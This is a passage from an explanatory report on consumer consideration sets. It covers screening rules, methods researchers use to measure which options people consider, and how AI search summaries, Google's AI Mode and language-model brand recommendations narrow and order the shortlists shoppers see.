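Under severe time pressure, simple rules can be more accurate than a full comparison. With a limit of 50 steps, the weighted score's accuracy fell to 12–28%, because there was no time to evaluate every option. Elimination by aspects was still 48–65% accurate. A person in a hurry therefore does better to check one important feature of every flat than to study only the first two flats.

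### Why correlated features help

The researchers drew each feature at random in the simulations, but real features tend to go together. Hauser and colleagues note that cars with large engines usually have plenty of leg room and boot space, and are often luxurious. Someone who wants all of these things can screen on engine size and get most of the others too.

To see how much this helps, suppose that four features are equally important, and that a person picks the best of six options on one feature and ignores the other three. If the features follow a normal distribution, the results are:

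| Correlation between any two features | Accuracy of using one feature | Average loss, compared with the best option |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 79% | 0.84 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.27 |
| −0.3 | 16% | 0.67 |

The loss is in standard deviations of a single feature. One cue is a good guide to overall value when the features are positively correlated, but almost useless when they are negatively correlated. The person still loses less with a negative correlation than in the other two cases, because every advantage comes with a drawback and all the options are worth about the same.

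In the simulations, simple rules became less accurate without dominated options, because the remaining options involved more trade-offs. Hauser and colleagues cite research in which simple rules perform better when features are negatively correlated, since mistakes then matter less. The apparent disagreement arises because the first result is about the share of the possible gain that people get, and the second is about how much they lose.

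If an assistant removes every flat that is worse than another on all counts, each flat left on the list is at least as good as any other on at least one feature. Price alone is then a poor guide to the best flat. But the person may lose little by choosing badly, as long as the assistant judged the flats on the features the person cares about.

### When a cue misleads

People can screen badly when they use a cue that is no longer reliable. Buyers who rejected Buicks unseen in 2008 were judging them by a brand reputation that no longer matched the cars' quality.

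Sellers also react to buyers' rules. If many people refuse to pay more than 120 euros, the owner of flat A can cut its price from 130 to 120, which puts it in the conjunctive consideration set and benefits guests. Hauser and colleagues argue that such reactions help simple rules keep working, because firms come to offer what buyers screen for.

But the owner of flat F can exploit the same rule without improving the flat. Suppose they advertise it at 95 euros and add a charge of 55 euros a night on the last page of the booking. F now passes the conjunctive rule alongside B and D, and its weighted score at the advertised price would be 8.1, the highest. Someone who overlooks the charge would book F, which has the lowest true score, even after comparing every flat in full. Someone who notices the charge has still spent time on a flat they would otherwise have discarded.

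The other flats on a list can also change which rule people use. Bell and colleagues simulated what would happen if the Subaru Impreza used fuel 10% more efficiently. About 45 more buyers in every 500 would consider it, but more would also consider a competitor, the Ford Focus. In their model, the better Impreza leads more people to screen on fuel economy, and the Focus does well on that too. The researchers did not observe this in real buyers, but it suggests that whoever compiles a list could change how people judge every flat on it by adding one with an outstanding feature.

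An assistant that compiles a list of flats also writes the cues next to each one, and it can get them wrong. If it says flat C is five minutes from the beach, the person may open the page, see that the walk takes 16 minutes and drop the flat. If it lists flat D at 140 euros instead of 110, the person discards D without opening the page that would have corrected the mistake.

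## How researchers find out which options were considered

A person can screen out a flat in seconds and have forgotten it an hour later. To count the options someone compared seriously, researchers therefore need an outward sign of consideration. They ask people, have them sort options into a set, read their browsing records, or work backwards from what they chose. Each method counts something different, so the same person can end up with several consideration sets. For someone who looked at 20 of 50 flats and compared five, the counts might be as follows (the numbers are illustrative):

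| Method | What counts as considered | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a week later | flats the person remembers and names | 2 |
| Sorting | flats the person puts in the "would consider" pile | 9 |
| Browsing records, by page | flats whose pages the person opened | 6 |
| Browsing records, by website | letting sites the person visited | 1 |
| Inference from choices | no set, only an estimated chance that people notice each flat | – |

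### Asking people, or having them sort

The simplest method is to ask people which options they considered. They either answer from memory (unaided recall) or tick options on a list (aided recall). The wording of the question can limit the answer. According to Carson and Louviere (2014), in *Statistical properties of consideration sets*, a study that Punj and Brookes published in 2002 asked buyers of new economy cars to name up to six cars they had seriously considered besides the one they bought, so nobody could report a set larger than seven.

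Carson and Louviere argue that people also leave out options they were never likely to choose. Someone who opened a flat's page, saw that it had no kitchen and closed it may not mention the flat, although they evaluated it. Surveys would then make consideration sets look smaller than they are, and the options in them more alike in quality. Hauser and Wernerfelt, however, point to a comparison of five working definitions and write that sets tend to be small compared with what is on the market whichever definition researchers use.

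What people say they considered can also differ from what they looked at. *Seen but not considered?* compared people's statements with eye-tracking records. Of the participants, 34% behaved as if they had formed a consideration set, but many of the product types they said they had not considered had received more visual attention rather than less. The researchers suggest that such statements partly measure preference. For example, a person who studies a flat for a minute and dislikes it may well say they never considered it.

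Sorting doesn't rely on memory, because people decide while the options are in front of them. In the format that Hauser and colleagues call a "bullpen", all the options appear on one screen, for example 32 GPS devices that differ in 16 features. When respondents move the mouse over a device, its details appear in a box in the middle. The devices they would consider go on the right of the screen, and they can add or remove devices until they are satisfied.

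The task gives researchers an explicit set for each person, which they can use to work out the screening rule. But adding a device takes only a click, while comparing it seriously takes effort, so a respondent could put 15 devices in the set but look closely at only three in a shop. The task also shows respondents every option, so it measures what they would consider if they saw everything.

### Browsing records

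Opening a product's page online takes some effort and leaves a record, so researchers increasingly treat an opened page as an option considered. Honka, Seiler and Ursu (2023) review this work in *Consumer Search* and use "consideration set" and "search set" to mean the same thing. The average set sizes they list for online shopping include 1.4 for cosmetics, 1.9 for shoes and 2.3 for used cars. They also list an average of 1.1 for new cars, compared with the 5 or 6 that marketing researchers usually give. The new-car study used phone locations to record which dealerships people visited, so a buyer who compared six cars online and drove to one dealer would have a set of one.

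De los Santos and colleagues, whose study of online bookshops rejected one-at-a-time search, used the records of about 150,000 internet users from 2002 and 2004. They counted a bookshop as searched if the buyer had visited its website in the seven days before buying a book. Buyers visited an average of about 1.3 of the 15 shops in the data, and for 76% of purchases the buyer had visited only one shop.

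These figures depend on the time window. With a seven-day window, 24% of purchases came after visits to two or more shops, compared with 18% for three days and 10% for the day of purchase alone. The researchers chose seven days because it was long enough to capture the search for a book, while a longer window would have picked up more unrelated visits. Only 13% of the 327,074 recorded visits fell within the seven-day window. Many of the others probably had nothing to do with books. Walmart's website, for instance, had 28,663 visits and only 183 book purchases.

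The options here are shops, so someone who looked at ten novels on Amazon and bought one has a consideration set of one shop. The records also cover only one computer per person, so they miss any price the buyer checked on a computer at work.

Bronnenberg, Kim and Mela (2016), in *Zooming In on Choice*, counted the same search in several ways. According to the Global Network for Advanced Management (2016), they used the browsing histories of about 1,000 people who bought a digital camera between September and December 2010. For the 967 buyers in the final data, the counts were:

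| What is counted | Average | Middle half of buyers | Top tenth of buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 2.8 | 1 to 4 | 6 or more |
| Websites | 3.5 | 1 to 4 | 8 or more |
| Camera models | 6.4 | 2 to 8 | 14 or more |
| Models, counted separately at each website | 9.0 | 2 to 10 | 21 or more |
| Page visits, including repeats | 13.9 | 3 to 15 | 32 or more |

The average set therefore ranges from 3 to 14, depending on what is counted. For a flat hunter, the number of models is the closest equivalent to the number of flats, since opening the same flat on two websites doesn't add another flat. A quarter of buyers looked at two models or fewer, while a few looked at so many that they raised the average.

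Part of the difference in how much camera buyers and book buyers searched comes from the unit counted, but even counting websites, camera buyers visited nearly three times as many. They had more reason to search, since a camera costs more than a book and varies in more ways, whereas a novel is the same in every shop. Amazon alone also made two-thirds of the book sales. The camera researchers followed people for longer, too. The average camera buyer began looking 15 days before buying, and a quarter began at least 19 days before. A seven-day window would have cut off the start of those searches, but it would have made little difference for the quarter of camera buyers who finished within about 35 minutes.

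Browsing records can also show when people narrow their options. Bronnenberg and colleagues found that the average price of the cameras a buyer looked at in the first half of the search explained 46% of the variation in what buyers eventually paid, measured on a logarithmic scale. The equivalent figure for resolution was 11%. Buyers seem to have settled early on a price range, and much less firmly on a number of megapixels. Yet they usually came across the camera they bought only near the end of the search, so a researcher who asked them halfway through which cameras they were considering would often have missed it.

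An opened page is still an imperfect sign that someone considered an option. People open pages by mistake, and they can rule out a flat from its photo and price without opening its page. Whether they considered that flat depends on the definition. In this report, considering an option means seriously comparing it with others before choosing, so this flat counts as seen but not considered.

### Inferring attention from choices alone

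Researchers often have only purchase records. They then need to know what was on offer, since a product may go unbought because the shop didn't have it or because the shopper didn't consider it, as Jagabathula, Mitrofanov and Vulcano point out in *Demand Estimation under Uncertain Consideration Sets* (2019). Confusing the two affects estimates of what people want. De los Santos and colleagues found that book buyers respond more strongly to price than a standard model suggests. That model assumes everyone sees every price, so when a shop cuts its price and people who never visit it don't react, the researcher concludes that they don't care about price.

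Economists can infer which options people considered from the choices they made, given some assumptions about how attention works. Yusufcan Masatlioglu, Daisuke Nakajima and Erkut Ozbay proposed a weak assumption in *Revealed Attention* (2012), that removing an option a person wasn't considering doesn't change which others they consider. Suppose a person choosing among flats A, B and C books A, but books C when B is no longer available. This looks irrational, because A is still available. But under the assumption, the person must have been considering B, since otherwise removing it would have changed nothing. And because they considered B and booked A, they must prefer A to B.

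The method works only when choices reverse in this way. If a person books A from every list that contains it, they may like A best, or A may be the only flat they notice. A lecturer at Columbia University notes in slides on the theory that consistent choices reveal nothing about preferences, and that the theory may be hard to test. The theory also assumes that a person considers the same flats every time they see the same list.

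Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti made attention a matter of chance in *Stochastic Choice and Consideration Sets* (2014). In their model, a person notices each option with a fixed probability, independently of the others, and takes the best of those they notice. If γ(x) is the probability of noticing x, then

P(x) = γ(x) × the product of (1 − γ(y)) over every option y that is better than x

Suppose a person prefers flat a to b and b to c, and notices them independently with probabilities 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. They book a whenever they notice it, which is 20% of the time. They book b if they miss a and notice b, which happens 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of the time. They book c if they miss a and b and notice c, which happens 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 7.2% of the time. The remaining 0.8% of the time, they notice nothing and book nothing.

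A researcher who assumed full attention would conclude from these shares that people like b best, and by a wide margin. The error shows when one flat is no longer available:

| Flats on the list | Books a | Books b | Books c | Books nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b and c | 20% | 72% | 7.2% | 0.8% |
| a and c | 20% | – | 72% | 8% |
| b and c | – | 90% | 9% | 1% |

When b is removed, a gains no bookings, and all of b's bookings that aren't lost go to c. A standard logit model fitted to the first row would divide b's bookings in proportion to the other shares and predict 71% for a and 26% for c. The table also shows the true ranking. Removing a raises b's share, but removing b leaves a's unchanged, so a must rank above b. And b's share with a on the list is 72/90 = 0.8 of its share without a, so people miss a 80% of the time.

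This works only if the probability of noticing an option doesn't depend on the other options in the set. A person who notices each flat with probability 0.4 would notice 20 of 50 on average, and 80 of 200. But in the snack experiments, people looked at a smaller share of the set as it grew. On long lists, the chance of noticing a flat also depends on its rank, and therefore on which flats are above it.

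A deeper limitation of the model is that researchers who have only lists and choices cannot tell whether a person didn't notice a flat or ruled it out. Imagine a second person who always looks at every flat, but whose moods vary. On any given day, there is an 80% chance that they find flat a unacceptable, and a 10% chance for each of b and c. They book the best flat that is acceptable that day. They choose each flat as often as the first person does, in every row of the table and from any other list.

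Aguiar, Boccardi and colleagues (2018) tested models of limited consideration in a large online experiment that varied both the available options and the effort needed to consider them. The standard random utility model, in which people evaluate every option and only their tastes vary, failed to explain the choices. The results suggested that people consider options at random and also differ in taste. Manzini and Mariotti's rule is a special case of random utility, so it fails too. A version in which the chance of considering an option depends on what else is on offer did better.

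### Telling inattention from dislike

In *What Do Consumers Consider Before They Choose?* (2021), Jason Abaluck and Abi Adams-Prassl use price changes as another way to find out which options people considered. If everyone compares two flats, X and Y, then raising X's price by 10 euros makes the same people switch from X to Y as cutting Y's price by 10 euros. If some people aren't paying attention, the two price changes can have different effects.

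Suppose guests who stayed in X last year get an offer to rebook it. Of these guests, 60% accept without looking at anything else. The other 40% compare X with Y. When the prices are equal, half of them choose each, and a 10-euro change in the price gap makes one in ten of them switch. If Y becomes 10 euros cheaper, only the guests who compare find out, and Y's share rises by 4 percentage points, from 20% to 24%. If X becomes 10 euros more expensive, the increase also prompts another 5% of guests to compare. Now 45% compare, 60% of them choose Y, and Y's share rises by 7 points, from 20% to 27%.

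If every guest considered every option, the two effects would be equal, however much guests liked or disliked Y. The 3-point gap comes from guests who started looking because of the price. It makes up 3/27, or one in nine, of Y's new bookings, which matches the 5 in 45 who had only just begun to compare. The gap alone doesn't show how many guests compare in total. To estimate that, a researcher needs prices that vary widely and an assumption, such as that everyone would look around if X became expensive enough.

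The method also assumes that an extra euro in price matters to a person in the same way whichever flat it is added to, and that the price changes are not responses to shifts in demand. Most importantly, the researcher has to specify what attracts attention. Abaluck and Adams-Prassl mainly study two cases. In one, as in the example, people stick with a default unless something about it prompts them to look at the other options. In the other, the chance of considering an option depends only on that option's own features.

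Lists can easily violate the second assumption. If an assistant sorts flats by price, a flat that becomes cheaper moves up and pushes others down, where people are less likely to notice them. Researchers would then have to include rank in their model.

Abaluck and Adams-Prassl tested their method in a laboratory experiment where they knew what each person could consider, and it recovered the true pattern from choices alone. They then applied it to American prescription drug insurance, where many people keep the same plan year after year. If people paid full attention, this would suggest that they find switching very burdensome, and moving them to a cheaper plan by default would achieve little because they would switch back. Once the analysis allowed for inattention, moving those who stood to save at least $300 brought large benefits. Abaluck and Compiani observe that most applied work in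 economics still assumes informed choices despite such results.

### Attention that spreads between options

In Manzini and Mariotti's model, noticing one flat doesn't affect whether a person notices another. Li, Tang and Zhang (2026) drop this assumption in *Associative Networks in Decision Making*. In their model, a person still notices some options at random, but each of these can then bring others to mind. Their example is the Xiaomi SU7, an electric car that looks very much like the Porsche Taycan. News about the Xiaomi may lead some buyers to consider the Porsche, which could explain why Porsche seemed unconcerned by the resemblance.

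In the example with three flats, suppose that noticing c, a dull flat next door to a, always leads people to look at a as well. People then consider a unless they notice neither a nor c, so a's share is 1 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 92%. Flat b gets 7.2%, and nobody books c. If the assistant removes c from the list, a's share falls back to 20% and b's rises to 72%. If c is fully booked but stays on the list, a's share stays at 92%.

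If people evaluate every option and only their tastes vary, adding an option can never raise another option's share. Here, adding c raises a's share from 20% to 92%. This is evidence against full attention with varying tastes, but it doesn't prove association, since c might also make a look better by comparison.

Li and colleagues show that researchers could work out how a person ranks products by observing how the person's choices change as products sell out, even if the shop keeps displaying the sold-out ones. Researchers couldn't always work out each product's chance of being noticed. If two products always bring each other to mind, they could estimate only the chance that the person notices at least one of them.

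*Stochastic Choice, Limited Attention, and Aggregation over Attributes* (Basu Mallik, Bhattacharya and Bhowmik, 2026) applies limited attention to features instead of options. Suppose a person choosing among three flats notices price with probability 0.6 and location with probability 0.9. Flat x is the cheapest, followed by y and z, while y has the best location, followed by x and z. The paper's multiplicative rule gives each flat one number per feature and multiplies them. The flat that ranks first on a feature gets the probability that the person notices that feature, and the other two flats split the probability that the person ignores it. The chance of booking is therefore 0.9 × 0.4/2 = 18% for y, 0.6 × 0.1/2 = 3% for x and 0.4/2 × 0.1/2 = 1% for z, so 78% of the time the person books nothing.

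That is a lot of people choosing nothing when they are likely to notice both features. The researchers interpret it as the effect of conflicting features and mental load. Their additive rule averages over the features and also gives credit for second and third place, here with weights of 1/2 for first, 1/3 for second and 1/6 for third. The resulting shares are 30% for x, 32.5% for y, 12.5% for z and 25% for choosing nothing.

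To estimate either model, a researcher needs to observe choices people make when they see only one feature at a time, and ordinary purchase records don't include this information. Basu Mallik and colleagues suggest that online shops could supply similar data, because shoppers filter by feature. But shoppers pick their own filters, so those who filter by price are probably the ones who care about it most.

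### Is consideration a separate stage at all?

Horowitz and Louviere (1995) argued in *What is the role of consideration sets in choice modeling?* that consideration reflects the same preferences as choice, so there is no need to treat it as a separate stage. If a consideration set were just the top of a person's ranking, all the methods above would be measuring something less interesting.

Someone choosing among the six flats from the comparison of screening rules might report every flat with a weighted score above 6.6 as considered. They would name A, D and B, and then book A. A researcher who knew the scores could predict both the set and the booking without assuming that the person first screened the flats and then chose from those left. The set still shows that the person likes D and B better than E, C and F, but this is information about preferences, not evidence of a separate screening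 stage.

A consideration set could be only the top of a single ranking. That possibility weakens a common argument for studying these sets, Hauser's estimate that the set accounts for about four-fifths of the uncertainty a choice model can explain. Knowing someone's top four out of 32 deodorants would narrow down their choice just as much either way.

Carson and Louviere show that researchers who fit a choice model only to the considered options will underestimate how much features matter. An expensive flat enters the set only if something else makes up for its price, so among the considered flats, price seems to make little difference. In their simplest model, where value follows a normal distribution around what the features predict, a feature appears to have 36% of its true effect for an option with an even chance of being considered, and 17% for an option with a one-in-ten chance. They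 add that the problem usually gets worse if different processes govern consideration and choice, so researchers need to model how options enter the set rather than just assume two stages.

Defenders of the two-stage model reply that some things affect one stage and not the other. According to Honka and colleagues, making an option easier to find leads people to look at it earlier and more often, while making it better leads more of those who look to buy it. Expedia's randomly ordered lists are the clearest case. Rank on those lists couldn't reflect anyone's preferences, and a high rank brought hotels more clicks but no more bookings per click.

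In *Modeling Unobserved Consideration Sets for Household Panel Data*, van Nierop, Paap and colleagues inferred people's consideration sets from their choices in an online experiment. The inferred sets agreed well with the sets people reported afterwards. This only partly answers Horowitz and Louviere, because the reports and choices would also agree if both reflected preferences. In households' supermarket purchase records, promotions had a significant effect in a model with a consideration stage but not in a model without one.

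Hauser and colleagues also defend separating the two stages by arguing that people often use simpler rules to screen than to choose. But a weighted score can imitate many of those rules, so predictive accuracy alone is unlikely to show whether they are right. *Consider or Choose?* (2023) goes to the opposite extreme from Horowitz and Louviere and assumes that people pick at random from the options they consider. This model predicted purchases about as well as much more elaborate ones. So a model can put nearly all of a person's preferences into either stage and still predict well.

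The objection is therefore much stronger against screening than against attention. A person who drops flat A because it costs 130 euros is acting on a preference, and a single score with a heavy weight on price may describe them well enough. But if they never scroll to the flat at rank 37, we can't tell from their not booking it whether they would like it.

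## Shortlists from AI search and shopping assistants

An assistant can do much of the screening before a person sees any options. When someone asks for a flat by the sea, it may name four instead of listing 50. That list is about as short as the consideration sets marketing researchers find, and the person does not see the flats the assistant left out.

### Recommendation agents before chatbots

Online shops offered this kind of help long before language models. *Double Agents*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, defines an electronic recommendation agent as a tool that learns which product features a shopper cares about and returns a sorted list of matching products. Häubl and Trifts (2000), in *Consumer Decision Making in Online Shopping Environments*, tested one in a simulated online shop. Shoppers told the agent how much each feature mattered and the lowest level they would accept, and it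 gave them a personal list of products. Häubl and Trifts also tested a comparison matrix, a table in which shoppers could line up several products and sort them by any feature.

Both the agent and the matrix made consideration sets smaller and better. Shoppers with the agent also spent less effort searching and made better purchases. The matrix improved purchases on some measures of quality.

An AI assistant can make a shopper's consideration set both smaller and better because it checks every product against the shopper's criteria, which the shopper rarely has time to do. Suppose the values of 50 flats follow a standard normal distribution, and a person compares five of them and books the best. If the five are chosen at random, the expected value of the best one is 1.16. If an assistant picks the five using a score that has a correlation of 0.3 with the person's true preferences, the expected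 value rises to about 1.6. With a correlation of 0.7, it is about 2.1, close to the 2.25 the person would get by comparing all 50.

The person's own instructions restrict the gain from using an agent. An agent applies a price limit strictly, but someone scrolling through the list might see the view from a flat just above the limit and make an exception.

An agent may also work for the seller. MIT Sloan Management Review calls tools "double agents" if they help shoppers choose while steering them towards certain products, such as General Motors' Auto Choice Advisor. Senecal and Nantel found in 2004 that shoppers who consulted a recommendation agent bought the recommended products twice as often as shoppers who got no recommendations, so a biased agent could shift many purchases. Häubl and Trifts's agent used only what the shoppers had told it, so their experiment tested this kind of software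 under favourable conditions.

The order of an agent's list matters, as it does in search results. *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Malthouse, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites Diehl (2005), among others, as evidence that agents lead people to consider fewer products and to focus on those near the top of the list.

### AI summaries above search results

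In 2024 Google began placing AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, on many of its results pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) covers 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app record their browsing. The researchers collected the 68,879 different Google searches these people made in March 2025 and ran each one again in April to see what the results page contained. About 18% produced an AI summary.

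People clicked an ordinary result on 8% of visits to search pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked a link inside the summary on only 1% of visits. They ended their browsing session after 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% of visits to pages without one.

This gap doesn't prove that summaries reduce clicks, because Google adds them to some kinds of search more often than others. It produced summaries for 60% of searches that began with a question word such as "who" or "why", but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Someone who asks when a museum opens may not need to click on anything, with or without a summary.

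Pew's researchers also had to infer clicks. They counted one only if the next page a person visited matched a link they had collected in April. If a result had dropped off the first page by then, they would have recorded a click on it as leaving Google for another site, so both click rates are probably too low.

Agarwal and Sen (2026), in the preliminary paper *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*, tested the effect of summaries in a field experiment. They paid 1,065 Americans who used Google in Chrome on a desktop computer to keep a browser extension installed for two weeks. The extension assigned people to groups at random. For 374 of them, it removed the AI summary whenever Google produced one and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. More than 95% of people in both groups noticed no change or were unsure.

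These two groups made 70,132 searches, and Google produced a summary for about 42% of them:

| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to outside websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without any such click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, summary at the top of the page | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, summary further down | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Clicks per search, no summary produced | 0.63 | 0.66 |

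Summaries therefore cut clicks by 38% on the searches where they appeared. The last row is a check on the method, because the extension changed nothing on those pages. The two groups behaved alike there. Pew's figures give a similar drop of 40%. People clicked on 15% of visits without a summary and about 9% of visits with one, including the 1% for links in the summary.

The effect came almost entirely from summaries at the top of the page, where Google placed more than 80% of them. On those pages, clicks on the first ordinary result fell from 0.23 to 0.12 per search, and clicks on the second fell from 0.09 to 0.04. The summary seems to draw attention away from the results that normally benefit most from their rank. But Google decided where each summary went, so the searches with a summary further down may have been different kinds of searches.

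People who saw summaries clicked less, but they didn't search more often to make up for it or rate their searches any better. People with and without summaries gave Google about 4 out of 5 for satisfaction, quality of information and ease of finding it.

Agarwal and Sen haven't yet separated the searches by type, so the effect could be larger or smaller for shopping. Clicks are also an imperfect measure of consideration here, because a person can read a summary that names four hotels without clicking on any of them.

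### Shortlists in Google's AI Mode

Agarwal and Sen's extension sent a third group of 295 people to AI Mode, Google's conversational search, which answers questions in text and takes follow-ups. They made 0.36 clicks to outside sites per search, compared with 0.52 for the group with ordinary Google, across all searches. Many uninstalled the extension or found ways around it, so the people who stayed probably minded AI Mode less than the rest. Even they rated their searches at only about 3 out of 5.

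People seemed more content with it in a 2026 usability study, Citation Labs' *The Funnel's New Gatekeeper*. In the study, 48 Americans recorded their screens and spoke their thoughts aloud while they drew up shortlists of two or three options for four purchases: a television with a soundbar, a washer and dryer for under $2,000, car insurance for a family with a teenage driver, and a laptop for a small business. After cleaning, the data covered 185 tasks, 149 in AI Mode and 36 in ordinary Google search. All the tasks in ordinary search were about laptops or insurance.

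The analysts counted a shortlist as adopted if it came straight from the AI's answer and the participant checked nothing outside it. Indig (2026), in *How consumers navigate high-stakes purchases in AI Mode*, a newsletter article by a partner in the study, gives an adoption rate of 74% for AI Mode overall and 88% for the laptop and insurance tasks. Citation Labs also gives both figures, but in one place it applies the 88% to all 149 AI Mode tasks. Its tables imply these counts:

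| Tasks | Adopted shortlists | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI Mode, laptop and insurance | 49 of 56 | 88% |
| AI Mode, television and washer-dryer | 68 of 91 | 75% |
| AI Mode, all four purchases | 117 of 147 | 80% |
| Ordinary search, laptop and insurance | 7 of 34 | 21% |
| AI Mode and ordinary search together | 124 of 181 | 69% |

Citation Labs attributes the 69% to AI Mode, but that figure is based on 181 tasks, more than AI Mode had, and the numbers fit only if the ordinary searches are included. None of the counts gives exactly 74%. The best single figure for AI Mode is therefore 80%, and the fair comparison with ordinary search is 88% against 21%.

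The reported 64% of participants who clicked nothing is also a share of tasks, not people, and it varied widely by product. Participants clicked nothing in 85% of insurance tasks and 69% of laptop tasks, but in only 47% of washer-dryer tasks. Citation Labs suggests that appliance buyers had to check details such as dimensions, which the AI's answer didn't always cover.

Participants built 56% of their shortlists themselves from several sources when they used ordinary search, compared with 5% when they used AI Mode for the same two purchases. They visited an outside website in 67% of the ordinary searches and 23% of all AI Mode tasks. When they left AI Mode, they usually did so to check a price or specification for something already on the list.

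Participants also relied heavily on the AI's order and wording. In 74% of AI Mode tasks, the participant's favourite was the first item in a group of recommendations, typically two to five items long. One participant preferred two insurers because the AI gave their prices in dollars, but gave only percentage discounts for two others. The AI couldn't determine what the friend in the task would pay. In 10 of the 16 insurance tasks that analysts could judge on this point, participants accepted such figures without checking whether they applied.

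Several features of the design may have exaggerated the contrast with ordinary search. Participants were choosing for an imaginary friend, so mistakes would not have affected them, and they had about 20 minutes for the whole study. Those who did a task in ordinary search had already done two in AI Mode, so their habits may have carried over. Ordinary results pages could also contain an AI summary. In nine of the 36 search tasks, participants relied on that summary and accepted its suggestions every time, much as people did in AI Mode.

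Citation Labs ran the study with a research firm, Clickstream Solutions. Citation Labs says it sponsored two earlier studies in the same series but names no funder for this one. It sells services that help brands appear in AI answers, and its report promotes its own tool for tracking them, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI shortlists decide what people buy. The analysts published enough counts for readers to find the errors in their headline, and they describe their percentages as directional. The gap between 88% and 21% is wide enough that some real difference probably remains.

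The study measured how many sources people consulted, but not how many products they compared. Participants who adopted the AI's shortlist consulted an average of 1.5 sources and took just under three minutes. The eight who built their own shortlists in AI Mode consulted an average of 3.4 and took over four minutes.

Counts of how many products people consider with and without an AI assistant are hard to find. Guo, Xu and Zhang (2026) review closely related recent work in *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition*. They cite Zheng and colleagues (2025) as finding that tools that suggest search queries can widen consideration sets, so an assistant that suggests where to look may have the opposite effect from one that suggests what to buy. They also describe a field experiment by Long and colleagues (2025) in which larger sets of recommendations could reduce purchases, partly because they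 discouraged people from starting to search. Häubl and Trifts's experiment, now 26 years old, still seems to be the most direct comparison.

### Generated sets

A shop's website recommends drills from a catalogue. A language model can name drills without a catalogue, and may name different ones the next time. Malthouse and colleagues call the few brands a model names in answer to a request a **generated set**. In Howard and Sheth's theory, buyers retrieved their options from their own memory, but with a generated set the model retrieves them and the buyer sees only the result.

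To measure which brands appear on the lists, the researchers sent the same requests to six models, two each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Each request asked for up to five brands in one of five categories: cordless drills, hiking jackets, coffee makers, cat food and boat cruises. They repeated each request 40 times per model, which gave 240 lists per category. They had listed the competing brands beforehand, mostly from market data, so they could also see which ones never appeared.

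They recorded how often each brand appeared and how high it ranked. To measure rank, they scored a brand 1 for first place on a list, 1/2 for second, 1/3 for third and so on, and 0 if it was missing. A brand's **mean reciprocal rank** is its average score over all lists. A brand that always comes second gets 0.5, as does one that tops half the lists and is missing from the other half.

The sets were very stable. DeWalt, Milwaukee, Makita, Bosch and Ryobi appeared on every list of drills. Since a list held at most five brands, all six models listed the same five each time, and only the order could differ. The same happened with cat food, and almost the same with cruises. The cruise figures must be rounded, because Disney Cruise Line had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.015 and so appeared on at least a few lists.

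Many well-known brands never appeared, including Black+Decker and Craftsman for drills, Braun and Philips for coffee makers, and L.L.Bean and Eddie Bauer for hiking jackets. A brand's prominence in market surveys explained little of this. Viking ranked well among cruises although its prominence score was far below Disney's. The best predictor was how often people searched for the brand on Google, but this correlation across 82 brands doesn't show what causes a model to name one.

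The sets changed when the request said more about the buyer. The researchers wrote 20 detailed requests each for drills and jackets, such as one from a teacher who needed a tough, affordable jacket for school trips. They sent each request to every model twice. They also tried requests that borrowed language from the marketing of Craftsman and L.L.Bean:

| Request | Lists with Craftsman | Lists with L.L.Bean |
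|---|---|---|
| Product category only | 0% | 0% |
| Buyer's needs described | 35.4% | 5.4% |
| Brand's own marketing language | 81.3% | 88.5% |

The models evidently had some information about both brands, but a buyer would have needed to word a request like an advertisement for them to recommend L.L.Bean reliably. The researchers picked these two brands because the models had left them out, so their rates could only go up, and the table can't show how much detailed requests change a typical brand's chances.

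How people describe their needs to an assistant therefore partly determines which options they see. Someone who asks only for "a cordless drill" gets practically the same five brands from any of the six models, so asking a second model adds almost no new options. Adding that they are a beginner on a small budget may change the list, but they can't know which details would bring up the drill that suits them best.

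These results may not carry over to every assistant. The researchers switched off web search, whereas AI Mode and many shopping assistants look products up. They also asked only for brand names and didn't observe anyone choosing from the lists. But the AI Mode study found a similar pattern, with three insurers making up about 64% of participants' final choices in AI Mode, compared with about 30% in ordinary search. A model working from memory would have more trouble with the holiday flats, since no flat is as famous as DeWalt. An assistant would have to search a booking site, and its list would depend on that site's catalogue and ranking.

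### A shortlist with the right options in the right order

In a mathematical model by Guo, Xu and Zhang, an AI assistant can leave buyers worse off even when it knows what they want. The market has three products of different quality. A shop sells two of them, and buyers without AI compare only those two. The assistant considers all three and shows each buyer the two that are worth most to them after subtracting the price. Buyers give too much weight to whichever feature, price or quality, stands out more in the pair they see.

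Suppose a villa is worth 200 euros a night to someone and costs 120, while a studio is worth 80 and costs 60. The villa is worth 2.5 times as much as the studio but costs only twice as much, so quality stands out more than price. The person books the villa and gains 200 − 120 = 80 euros.

Now an assistant finds a cottage on another site, worth 168 euros to this person and priced at 90, and the competition lowers the villa's price to 115. The assistant correctly ranks the villa first, with a gain of 85 euros, and the cottage second, with a gain of 78. But the villa costs 28% more than the cottage and is worth only 19% more, so price stands out. If the person then counts quality at 70% of its true worth, the villa seems to offer 140 − 115 = 25 euros and the cottage 117.6 − 90 = 27.6. They book the cottage and gain 78 euros, less than before, although the villa is still on the list and has become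 cheaper.

Buyers as a whole can still gain in the model, because others pay lower prices or find something that suits them better. The size of the effect depends on how strongly a shortlist distorts people's judgement, and Guo, Xu and Zhang have no data on real buyers to measure this. In the model, buyers no longer undervalue quality if the AI picks the product and they only approve the purchase, but in some markets sellers respond by raising their prices.

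## Choosing among AI-written drafts, code, images and ideas

Suppose the person who booked a flat now wants to ask its owner for a late checkout. The assistant could write one message or 50. The 50 messages are a presented list, like the 50 flats, but they have no price, brand or guest rating to screen on, so the person has to read each one to judge it. At the pace assumed earlier for flat descriptions, a 150-word message takes about 45 seconds to read, and all 50 would take over 37 minutes.

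Unlike drafts, images and ideas, code can be run. If a task comes with a test, a computer can discard every version that fails before anyone reads one. Without a test, a programmer has to read the code or try it out.

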